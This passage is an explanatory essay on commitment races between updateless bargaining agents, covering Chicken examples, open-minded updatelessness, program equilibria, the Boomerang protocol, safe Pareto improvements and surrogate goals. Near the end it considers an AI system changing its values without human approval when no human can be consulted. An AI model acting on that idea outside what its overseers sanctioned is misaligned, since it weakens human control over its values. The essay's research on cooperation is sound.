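Suppose Ann starts out 90 per cent sure that Ben would yield to a fixed policy, and thinks that otherwise he is bound to go straight. She compares two policies. One is to go straight whatever he does. The other is flexible: she swerves if he is bound, and if he isn't, they both swerve. With the payoffs used earlier, always going straight gives her 4 against a yielder and 0 against a bound opponent, and the flexible policy gives her 3 and 1. (These figures are an illustration and come from no published model.)

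| Ann's starting belief that Ben would yield | Always straight | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.6 |

At 90 per cent, Ann chooses to go straight. If Ben has the same belief about her, he does too, and they get 0 each. Neither swerves at the last moment, although both can now see that swerving would be worth 1. They allowed for this case when they chose their policies and accepted the loss, much as the loser of the coin toss accepts paying $100.

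Each driver started out wrongly expecting the other to yield, although agents who reason as they do don't yield. Neither hurried or miscalculated. A little more thought about each other might have corrected the mistake, but an updateless agent judges her policy by the beliefs she began with. Choosing a policy in advance therefore removes the race to act early, but early ignorance can still do damage.

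A worse crash would make the drivers more careful. If crashing gave each a payoff of −98, Ann would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that Ben would yield to prefer going straight. If each driver were only 90 per cent sure that the other would yield, both would choose the flexible policy and get 3.

### What it costs not to react

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that every agent faces a trade-off. If Ann lets her action depend on what she learns about Ben, she avoids crashes but gives him a way to influence what she does. Ignoring what she learns removes that influence, but then she can't use the information.

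In the same example, suppose Ann could find out which kind of opponent Ben is, then go straight if he would yield and swerve if he is bound. If she starts out 90 per cent sure that he would yield, she would expect 3.7, slightly more than the 3.6 from always going straight. But some yielders may notice that she reacts this way and go straight to make her swerve. If more than one yielder in 27 does so, she would have done better not to react. If she starts out only 50 per cent sure, reacting is worse once more than one yielder in three does so. How much she should ignore therefore depends on her starting belief, and Soto argues that no rule gives the right answer for every starting belief.

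Soto argues that Ann can't avoid the problem by learning everything and deciding afterwards which facts to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned, Ben can influence it too, and if it doesn't, she has in effect made it in advance.

She could avoid this problem if she knew exactly when each fact would help. For example, if she expected only a quiz-show host to ask her for the trillionth digit of pi, she could plan to work it out on stage and forget it afterwards. But bargainers rarely know which situations they will face, or even which facts they could learn.

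Ann also learns about Ben by thinking about him. Even a rough guess about his incentives gives her some information about what he will do, so she has a reason to decide what she will react to before she has thought much about him. Demski has described a meeting between two updateless agents as a race to make the least informed decision.

The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally recommended that an agent not simulate the other side until after making its own commitment. Four days after publishing it, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. If Ann refuses to simulate Ben, she avoids giving way to him, but she also commits without knowing what he has already done.

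Much greater intelligence would not necessarily help. Soto compares the problem to the game of Go. A program that keeps improving will eventually beat any given person, but beating a copy of itself stays as hard as before, because the copy improves too. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. Expecting the improvement in coordination to outweigh the other effect requires an argument.

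Competition may not favour updateless agents either. An agent that bets everything on an early belief is like a gambler who maximises his expected wealth and usually goes broke sooner than one who stakes only part of it. But agents who always adjust to their opponents may lose most of what they have to agents who don't. Soto thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that most superintelligences will settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and easily coordinate to avoid races.

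### Whether updateless agents should fear information

Yudkowsky didn't recognise this picture of updatelessness. In his view, an updateless agent reacts to what she learns in the way her past self would have wanted, so she doesn't need to stay ignorant unless an opponent punishes her for knowing something. He thinks such an opponent should end up worse off for punishing her.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can safely hear anything, and said that describing agents as scared of information was a simplification. An agent has to decide in advance whether a fact will change its action. Ann can learn that Ben's steering wheel is missing and still go straight, but whether she should depends on her starting belief. Two agents with different starting beliefs may choose policies that clash, just as two agents with different ideas of fairness may.

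Soto's argument seems stronger on this point, because the drivers in the example crash even though both are fully informed by the time they meet. Yudkowsky could still answer that sane agents wouldn't begin with such a belief, or would refuse a greedy demand only some of the time. But that is a claim about which policy they would choose, and being updateless doesn't guarantee that they would choose it.

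Other readers questioned whether there is a race at all. One argued that neither agent really decides first, because each only discovers what its program was always going to do. Soto replied that neither agent knows the result while it is still reasoning. Each may believe that how it reasons, as well as its final move, affects what the other does, and that belief is enough to start a race.

Another reader suggested that an agent should update on its calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still pay up after losing an ordinary coin toss. It would lose money in a counterfactual mugging based on a digit of pi, but the reader considered that acceptable because the case is so unlikely. Soto objected that philosophers have long doubted there is a sharp line between facts known by calculation and facts known by observation.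 Soto also objected that an agent that adopts this rule can't be sure others will, so some of them may exploit what it calculates about them.

In practice, a policy influences Ben only if he can predict it better than chance, which limits all these arguments. A reader pointed out that Ann could make herself very hard to predict by letting a random number decide. This would stop an opponent from exploiting her reactions, but she would also lose any influence over him. If both drivers became unpredictable, they would be playing ordinary Chicken again.

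### Possibilities the agent had never considered

Ann may have left a possibility out of her starting beliefs, rather than just giving it the wrong probability. Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of such a possibility.

In their version of Chicken, adapted here to Ann and Ben, Ben predicts Ann perfectly and moves first. A crash costs her 10, yielding costs her 1, and winning costs her nothing. An ordinary Ben goes straight only if he predicts that she would swerve in response. A "crazy" Ben goes straight whatever she would do. (He needn't be mad. Macé and colleagues think it more plausible that he has bound himself to a standard of fairness that she has never thought of.)

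If Ben is crazy with probability *c*, Ann loses 10*c* on average by always going straight. If her policy is to swerve when he goes straight, she loses 1, because even an ordinary Ben will then go straight. Swerving is therefore the better policy if *c* is above one tenth.

Now suppose it has never occurred to Ann that Ben might be crazy. She plans to go straight, expecting him to swerve, and is surprised when he doesn't. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan. An open-minded one asks what probability it should have assigned to the new possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best under that probability. If Ann decides she should have assigned a probability of one half to Ben being crazy, she swerves.

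This is still a form of updatelessness. If she decides that the right starting probability was 5 per cent, she goes straight and crashes, even though she can infer that this Ben must be crazy, because an ordinary Ben would have foreseen her policy and swerved. At that starting probability, her policy loses 0.5 on average, while swerving loses 1.

Ann's open-mindedness gives Ben a new way to exploit her. If he is ordinary but knows that she would swerve once she thought of crazy opponents, he can go straight to make her think of them. The table shows Ann's payoffs when she revises her starting belief to one half.

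| | Ben is ordinary | Ben is crazy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann never revises her plan | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Ann revises her plan | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues also define a cautious variant, in which the agent revises its plan unless doing so would let others exploit it. In this game, a cautious Ann never swerves, so she does as badly as a closed-minded one. They prefer the fully open version and accept that opponents will sometimes exploit it. That seems right with these numbers, since a cautious Ann avoids losing 1 to ordinary opponents but loses 9 more against crazy ones.

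But an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues give three possible reasons: openness may take more computing power, it may lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse, or others may respond better to a closed-minded agent. The third reason brings back the race, because a fixed policy is easier for other agents to simulate and so can work better as a commitment. An agent that notices this has a reason to stop revising its policy before its rivals do.

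Soto therefore sees open-mindedness as a way to choose better partial commitments, though the trade-off remains. A defender of the approach replied that if an agent knows of specific reasons why staying open would hurt it, stopping can be the right choice under the theory itself. If it knows of none, it has no good reason to expect harm and may as well stay open. That seems right as advice, but two agents who both find such a reason early could still stop being open-minded and end up in conflict.

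*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues for an open-minded version of updateless decision theory (UDT). It opens with a counterfactual mugging repeated on a single coin toss, which shows how much can depend on one early belief. Judged from before the toss, each request for $100 is worth granting, so a fully updateless agent who has lost the toss keeps paying as long as the predictor keeps asking.

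### Borrowing the judgement of a later self

Open-minded agents follow the policy they should have chosen at the start, judged by what they understand now. Ann would therefore ask what she would have committed to if she had been as intelligent then as she is today. It isn't obvious how closely this hypothetical earlier Ann should resemble Ann today.

If the imagined earlier Ann knows everything that today's Ann knows, she knows that Ben has thrown out his steering wheel, and she will swerve. If she knows only what the real earlier Ann knew, she may be 90 per cent sure that everyone yields. The useful version of her has today's concepts and reasoning but none of the facts that Ben could use against her.

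Sometimes nobody can say whether a fact counts as part of an agent's intelligence or as information. Suppose Ann has become good enough at analysing programs to work out that Ben's program always goes straight. If this is part of her intelligence, the earlier Ann should have it and will give in, but if it is information about Ben, the earlier Ann should lack it and may stand firm. The digit of pi raises the same difficulty. Today's Ann may know that the digit is even, and to treat it as a fair coin she has to imagine someone with her mathematical ability who hasn't worked out the digit.

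Philosophers disagree about even simpler cases. Under one popular rule, when someone thinks of a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. Macé and colleagues cite critics who point out that the new possibility may itself be evidence about the old ones. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew tried to adapt the standard arguments about how people should respond to evidence, but some of the resulting rules seemed too weak and others too strong. He concluded that rationality constrains people far less when they think of something new than when they learn new evidence.

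Macé and colleagues leave open how to set the starting probabilities. They lean towards giving the agent general principles for assigning them, which it could improve on reflection, but two reasonable agents could adopt different principles. In their game, Ann goes straight if she settles on a probability of 9 per cent but swerves if she settles on 11 per cent.

An agent can't avoid these questions entirely by being closed-minded. If a chess player's plan turns out to require an illegal move, she has to do something else, and her original plan doesn't specify what.

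### When both sides decide how long to think

Wei Dai has raised the possibility that an agent's decision to think less is correlated with its opponent's. If Ann commits early because of some argument, an opponent who reasons as she does will find the same argument and commit early too.

In the earlier example of hasty commitments, both agents commit immediately and get 4 each, although they would get 5 each by thinking first. A lone committer gets 7 and leaves the other 3. But suppose Ann believes that Ben will make the same choice as she does with probability *m*. She then expects 7 − 3*m* from committing and 3 + 2*m* from thinking, so she does better to think first if *m* is above 80 per cent. (The probability is again only an illustration.)

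Not everyone accepts this way of counting. If Ann is a best responder, she ignores any resemblance between Ben's choice and her own. Updateless agents usually take it into account, but they need to be quite sure of it. To estimate *m*, Ann has to think about how Ben reasons, and she was still deciding whether to do that.

DiGiovanni doubts that the link between an AI system's demand and its opponent's will often be strong enough to deter greed. The system may have learned from experience that it does well by keeping commitments it would have wanted to make. But that gives it little reason to think that its own greedy demand would cause an unfamiliar opponent to make one too. If the opponent has to commit without seeing the system's commitment, a system that expects to gain by being greedy may have no reason to hold back.

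Researchers have begun to look for this kind of reasoning in language models. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a 2026 study, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in game-theoretic scenarios. Models that seemed to favour copies of themselves cooperated because they believed the other player's policy was correlated with their own. They cooperated just as much with a stranger whose policy was correlated in the same way.

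This gives Dai's point some empirical support, since a model that cooperates for this reason might also hold back from committing. But cooperating in these scenarios is simpler than deciding how long to think, and the study also found large differences between model families. Some families responded in opposite ways to the same instructions to be rational, so a model that assumes every opponent reasons as it does will sometimes be wrong.

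*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) concerns the predictions such reasoning requires when agents influence each other without communicating. Discussing related work, Chan notes that some recent models already reason about correlated decisions, which seems to help them at least avoid defecting against identical copies. Cooperation between different models may require much more advanced abilities. A model that expects others to think as it does and cooperate can be exploited by one that doesn't, and Chan cites some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable to this.

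## Conditional commitments, delays and agreed fallbacks

Ann has to guess how Ben reasons because her commitment takes no account of his. Her guess would matter less if she could commit to swerve only when Ben had committed to swerve too. Some researchers therefore want to change the kind of commitments agents make, instead of stopping them from committing. They have proposed commitments that depend on each other, commitments that stay tentative for a while, and agreements that reduce the harm when commitments clash.

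### Programs that read each other

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before it acts. A pair of programs is called a program equilibrium if neither player can do better by switching to another program. Suppose Ann and Ben both submit this program for Chicken: "If the other program is identical to this one, swerve; otherwise, go straight." Both swerve and get 3. If Ben submits a different program, Ann's goes straight and he gets at most 1, so he has no reason to switch. The same is true for Ann, so this pair is a program equilibrium, even though both swerving isn't an equilibrium of ordinary Chicken.

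DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, credit Preston McAfee with a similar 1984 program for the prisoner's dilemma. They note that countries could similarly pass climate bills that bind them only if other countries' bills contain certain terms.

In 2010, Adam Kalai and three co-authors proved the commitment folk theorem. Roughly, if players can make their commitments depend on each other's, they can reach any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what he could guarantee himself alone. In Chicken, Ann can guarantee herself 1 by swerving, so the right commitments can support payoffs of 3 and 3, 4 and 1, or any lottery between them.

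The theorem doesn't single out one of these deals, because conditional commitments can support every division of a pie of 10, including those that give one side everything, just as in the Nash demand game. Ann might submit a program that accepts only 7 for her and 3 for Ben, and otherwise demands all 10. Ben might submit one that accepts only 3 for Ann and 7 for him, and otherwise demands all 10. Each program reads the other correctly, finds that its condition isn't met, and demands all 10.

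Ann and Ben could try to choose a deal before they write their programs. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that this may require them to agree on what would happen without one. Suppose someone suggests tossing a coin to decide who swerves. The toss has an expected value of 2.5 for each of them. If each expects the other to swerve without the toss, each expects 4, so both turn it down. Even if Ann privately expects less than 2.5, she has a reason to claim she expects 4.

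DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong, in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, slot 2 is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0. Ann thinks Ben will probably submit a program that picks slot 2 but will switch to slot 1 if it reads that her program always picks slot 1. Her best response is therefore a program that always picks slot 1. Ben reasons the same way about her and submits a program that always picks slot 2, so there is no meeting. Both could have made their programs depend on the other's code, but each expected to do better with a program that ignored it.

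Private information is another obstacle, because Ann may know how well she would do in a fight and Ben may not believe what she tells him. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton extended conditional commitments to cover disclosure as well as action. Ann could commit to revealing her strength only to an opponent who has committed to revealing his. That could prevent a fight caused by ignorance, but two fully informed sides may still want different deals.

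### Agents that learn to agree on a plan

Agents may be unable or unwilling to show each other their code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a procedure that doesn't require them to. At each step of a game, every agent proposes an action. The agents see all the proposals and then decide whether to commit. If they all commit, they must act as proposed; otherwise, they all act freely.

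Zhu and colleagues trained agents to maximise their own rewards under this procedure, taking into account how their proposals affected other agents' decisions to commit. In a prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, while agents trained independently without the procedure learned to defect. The agents trained with the procedure still defected whenever there was no joint commitment, and they refused to commit to cooperating when the other agent proposed to defect.

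In another game, an agent can give way, losing 1 while the other agent gains 2. Neither has a reason to give way in a single step. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several steps at once, the agents learned to take turns, and each gained a net 1 every two steps. The procedure also worked in a game where agents contribute to a shared fund. When training penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting alone, the agents accepted more than 99 per cent of joint proposals, even in groups of ten.

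In all the games that Zhu and colleagues tested, selfish play leaves everyone worse off than a fairly obvious, even-handed plan would. Chicken is harder because the players may disagree about what they would get without a plan. Ann could propose to go straight while Ben swerves, and refuse to commit to anything else. If Ben insisted on the reverse, they would be back in ordinary Chicken.

### A steering wheel that comes back

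To write a conditional commitment, an agent has to know in advance which of the other side's commitments would clash with its own. *Boomerang*, a proposal for dealing with some commitment races, gives agents time to find out. They publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain network or an international body, that timestamps each one. Each commitment then stays tentative for a fixed period.

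Before the period ends, the agent submits a final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. The agent scrambles this decision so that others can't read it yet but can later check that it hasn't changed. Only the agent whose period ends later can make its decision depend on the other's. An agent can't gain by leaking its decision early, because anyone who learns the decision can cancel the commitment.

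Ann and Ben play a version of Chicken adapted from the post. Each driver gets −100 for a crash, −20 for swerving, and 10 for going straight while the other swerves. The tentative period lasts one minute.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Ann publishes a commitment to go straight |
| 0:02 | Ben hasn't seen it and publishes the same commitment |
| 0:53 | Ben submits a scrambled decision to withdraw if Ann doesn't |
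| 0:55 | Ann submits a scrambled decision not to withdraw |
| 1:01 | Ann's tentative period ends |
| 1:02 | Ben's tentative period ends |
| 1:07 | Both have revealed their decisions, so Ann goes straight and Ben swerves |

Ben's decision is never worse for him than insisting on going straight. If Ann withdraws, he gets 10 either way, and if she doesn't, he gets −20 instead of −100. Ann can work this out, so she has good reason to keep her commitment. With these payoffs, keeping it is better for her if she is more than about 73 per cent sure that Ben will give way.

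The drivers can also use the minute to look for a better outcome. Suppose Ben offers to stop if Ann does, to declare publicly that she is the braver driver, and to pay her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would get −1 instead of −20. But his offer becomes final only after her deadline, so she can't yet rely on it. A further rule solves this by letting Ben allow Ann to make her decision conditional on his later one.

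The protocol prevents the crash, but the first to commit still has an advantage. Ann gets 10 and Ben gets −20 because she published her commitment one second earlier, so both still have a reason to hurry. *Boomerang* accepts this and aims to confine the race to the very beginning.

An agent that submits its final decision early hints that it won't withdraw, so agents could race to submit first. The post suggests making everyone wait for part of the tentative period before submitting. The rule that allows better deals can also cause a problem near the deadline. Ann might reject Ben's offer in the hope of a larger payment, and he might not have time to make a new one. The post suggests a cut-off for offers, so that both know which one is the last.

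A bigger problem is that while Ann's commitment is tentative, Ben might be able to bind himself outside the shared system and show her that he has done so. She would then do best to withdraw, so the protocol could give a latecomer an extra minute to overtake her. *Boomerang* requires the shared system to be cheaper, more convenient or more credible than the alternatives, and says this is probably the hardest part of the proposal. Ben might also go straight despite coming second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Making agents anonymous would prevent that, but would also stop them from building good reputations.

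DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, argues that agents may refuse revocable commitments altogether. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if it clashed with the other's. But if a system is known to withdraw, the other has a reason to demand more, so both may prefer demands they can't take back.

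### Making a clash less costly

Another approach is to reduce the damage from the clashes that still happen. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no side worse off than it would have been without the change, however the original bargaining would have turned out. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as the war would have. Neither country has to accept that the other's claim is fair. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

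The guarantee matters because it may be impossible to predict how the original bargaining would go. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can either let two people play Chicken or have them each receive $5. Which option is better for the two people depends on how they would play Chicken. With a safe Pareto improvement, nobody has to predict how the original game would be played.

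Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a pie of 10. Each either commits to demanding 7 or stays flexible. If both are flexible, they get 5 each. If only one is committed, that one gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both are committed, they clash and get 0 each. Before either commits, they agree that an arbitrator will give them 2 each after any clash, with the other 6 lost.

If the agreement doesn't change when they clash, both benefit. But they now have less to fear from a clash, so they may bind themselves more often. The table shows what happens in the equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. (The example is only an illustration.)

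| | Chance that each is bound | Chance of a clash | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clash gives 0 each | 40% | 16% | 4.20 |
| A clash gives 2 each, and behaviour stays the same | 40% | 16% | 4.52 |
| A clash gives 2 each, and behaviour adjusts | 67% | 44% | 3.67 |

If bargainers respond to an agreement about clashes by making harsher demands, they end up worse off than they would have been without the agreement. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, as when insured people take less care.

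### Keeping the incentives the same

One way to prevent harsher demands is to improve the other outcomes too, so that the players face the same choice as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld do this in a version of Chicken where Ben can also concede completely, which gives Ann 8 and him 0. He would never do this on his own, because swerving always gives him more. But under an agreement, he can concede and Ann can pay him part of the 8.

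They each privately write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. Under the agreement, what they write determines what they do and how much Ann pays.

| What they write | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Ann dares, Ben swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Ann swerves, Ben dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if Ann writes "dare" and Ben writes "swerve", Ben concedes and Ann pays him 3. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2.

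Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This halves all the differences between outcomes, so the players have no new reason to dare. In the mixed equilibrium, both still dare one time in six, but the agreement raises each player's expected payoff from 2.67 to 3.83. A player who was sure of winning still gets 5.

The method relies on players behaving the same way in games with the same structure, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states as a formal assumption. It also needs either slack in the original game, such as Ben's unused option to concede, or another way to improve the payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that in randomly generated games, such agreements are possible much more often when players can pay each other. If players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result, a suitable agreement exists in nearly every game where the players'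 total payoff can vary.

### Who has to know what

Ben may not trust Ann to keep her demands the same. DiGiovanni describes two conditions that Ben might insist on before accepting a fallback. Under participation independence, Ann makes the same demand as she would have made if Ben hadn't taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, she makes the same demand as she would have made if she had known in advance that he wouldn't take part.

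Suppose Ann demands 6 out of 10 whether or not Ben accepts the fallback, but only because she expects him to accept it. If she had known he would refuse, she would have demanded 5. She satisfies the first condition but not the second. If Ben refuses, he faces a higher demand than he would have without the prospect of a fallback, and both suffer the full loss if their demands clash. DiGiovanni thinks it is still unclear whether the second condition is necessary.

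Both conditions concern what Ann would have done in a situation that never arose. If Ben can read her program, he may be able to check this. Otherwise, he may have to trust her, and she has a reason to claim that she would have demanded 6 anyway.

Surrogate goals may make checking easier. Suppose Ben could threaten to burn Ann's crops, and carrying out the threat would cost him 5. Ann sends an agent to bargain for her and designs it to care about a worthless statue as well as the crops. Carrying out a threat against the statue would cost Ben 4.9, and the agent gives in to that threat exactly as often as it would to the threat against the crops. Ben threatens the statue instead because carrying out that threat would cost him slightly less. If the agent refuses to give in, Ann loses a statue she never cared about and keeps her crops.

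Ben would then need to verify only the agent's goals, not what Ann would have demanded in other circumstances. But the agent really has to care about the statue. If it were less willing to give in to protect the statue than to protect the crops, Ben would go back to threatening the crops.

### Agreeing on the fallback

Bargainers can also fight over which fallback to adopt. Ann might propose that a clash gives her 4 and Ben 2, while he proposes the reverse. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

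DiGiovanni and colleagues' partial solution uses programs that can renegotiate. Each program contains an ordinary bargaining program as its default. If the two defaults would clash, each side lists the outcomes it would accept instead. If the lists overlap, a rule both sides already share picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. If they don't, both programs follow their defaults and clash.

In the meeting example, Ann's list could include slot 1 and any outcomes that are no better than slot 1 for either side. It would then include slot 3, which gives each of them 1. Ben gets no more from slot 3 than he would from accepting slot 1, so offering it doesn't reward him for holding out. Ben can offer slot 3 for the same reason, and they meet in that slot instead of not at all.

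Ann's list also has to depend on Ben's. Suppose his list contains slot 3 and a coin toss between slot 1 and no meeting. The coin toss is worth 1.5 to Ann and 0.5 to Ben. If her list contains the coin toss but not slot 3, she gets 1.5. If she includes slot 3 regardless of what his list contains, the shared rule might pick it, and she would get only 1.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player always does at least as well by using a program that guarantees each side the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient deal. In the earlier pie example, the efficient deals are 7 and 3, 5 and 5, and 3 and 7, so each side is guaranteed 3. But if Ann could also demand all 10, the lowest efficient payoff would be 0, which is no better than a failed sale. The guarantee would then be useful only when a clash is worse than getting nothing, as in a war. DiGiovanni and colleagues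 also show that rational players may do no better than this minimum.

The proof assumes that players choose their programs independently, that they can read each other's code exactly, and that Ann doesn't expect Ben to punish her for offering a fallback. The argument for the last assumption is that Ann can offer the fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder because of it. If Ben did bargain harder, he would lose the fallback that made doing so safe.

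DiGiovanni has since identified two weaknesses in this argument. First, the published algorithm offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same general type of program, even one that renegotiates more aggressively, so it invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but the fix needs checking. Second, Ben may avoid reading Ann's program in detail, for fear of being influenced by it, and simply bargain harder against anyone who uses fallbacks. He then wouldn't see the condition meant to deter him.

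### What remains of the 2025 solution

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* also offers a way to limit the damage from a clash, though its author originally claimed much more for it. The post argued that agents are under little time pressure, because their most important deadline is the moment they look at the other side's commitment. Until then, they could take as long as they liked to decide what to commit to.

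On 13 April 2025, the author was less sure that agents could avoid accidentally imagining each other too accurately, but still gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. Three days later, the author withdrew the main argument because agents might still gain by yielding to opponents that had committed blindly, like the "rocks" discussed earlier.

The author still defends the rule for destroying part of the other side's share, arguing that it stops a small overlap between commitments from turning into a disaster. The table extends the earlier example, in which Ann and Ben each claimed 5.1 out of 10, to larger claims. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own claim leaves for the other, plus an amount equal to half its own shortfall.

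| Each side claims | Overlap | Each side gets | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| 5.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 6.67 | 3.33 | 0 | 10.0 |

The loss is three times the overlap, so two sides that each claim two thirds of the pie lose everything. According to the post, large overlaps would be much more destructive, but superintelligent agents should be able to predict each other's claims well enough to avoid them. That is harder to rely on if agents commit before thinking or hold different standards of fairness. In the grain dispute between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards, the claims overlapped by 1.67 out of 10.

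### Leaving the choice to later agents

People don't have to work out the best way to bargain now if better-informed agents can do it later. Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni would both leave much of the choice to more capable AI systems, and Kokotajlo adds that those systems could postpone it too. They could study commitment races and cooperation in general, but avoid thinking in detail about what particular opponents might commit to until they had found a bargaining strategy with good properties. This would let them learn more without giving opponents as much influence over their decision.

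Waiting has its own risks. In the earlier example of hasty commitments, an agent that thinks first gets only 3 if the other agent has already committed, and the other agent gets 7. Kokotajlo's approach also requires an agent to recognise which thoughts are dangerous before it has them.

Early decisions may also limit what later agents can do. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, as a safeguard against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when no human could be consulted.

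The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current AI models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. DiGiovanni reports that the models the group has tried are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background, though they can help with some tasks. Later models may do better, but some choices might have to be made before then. For example, surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, an agent that no longer has much to lose from a threat might already have set its demands too high.
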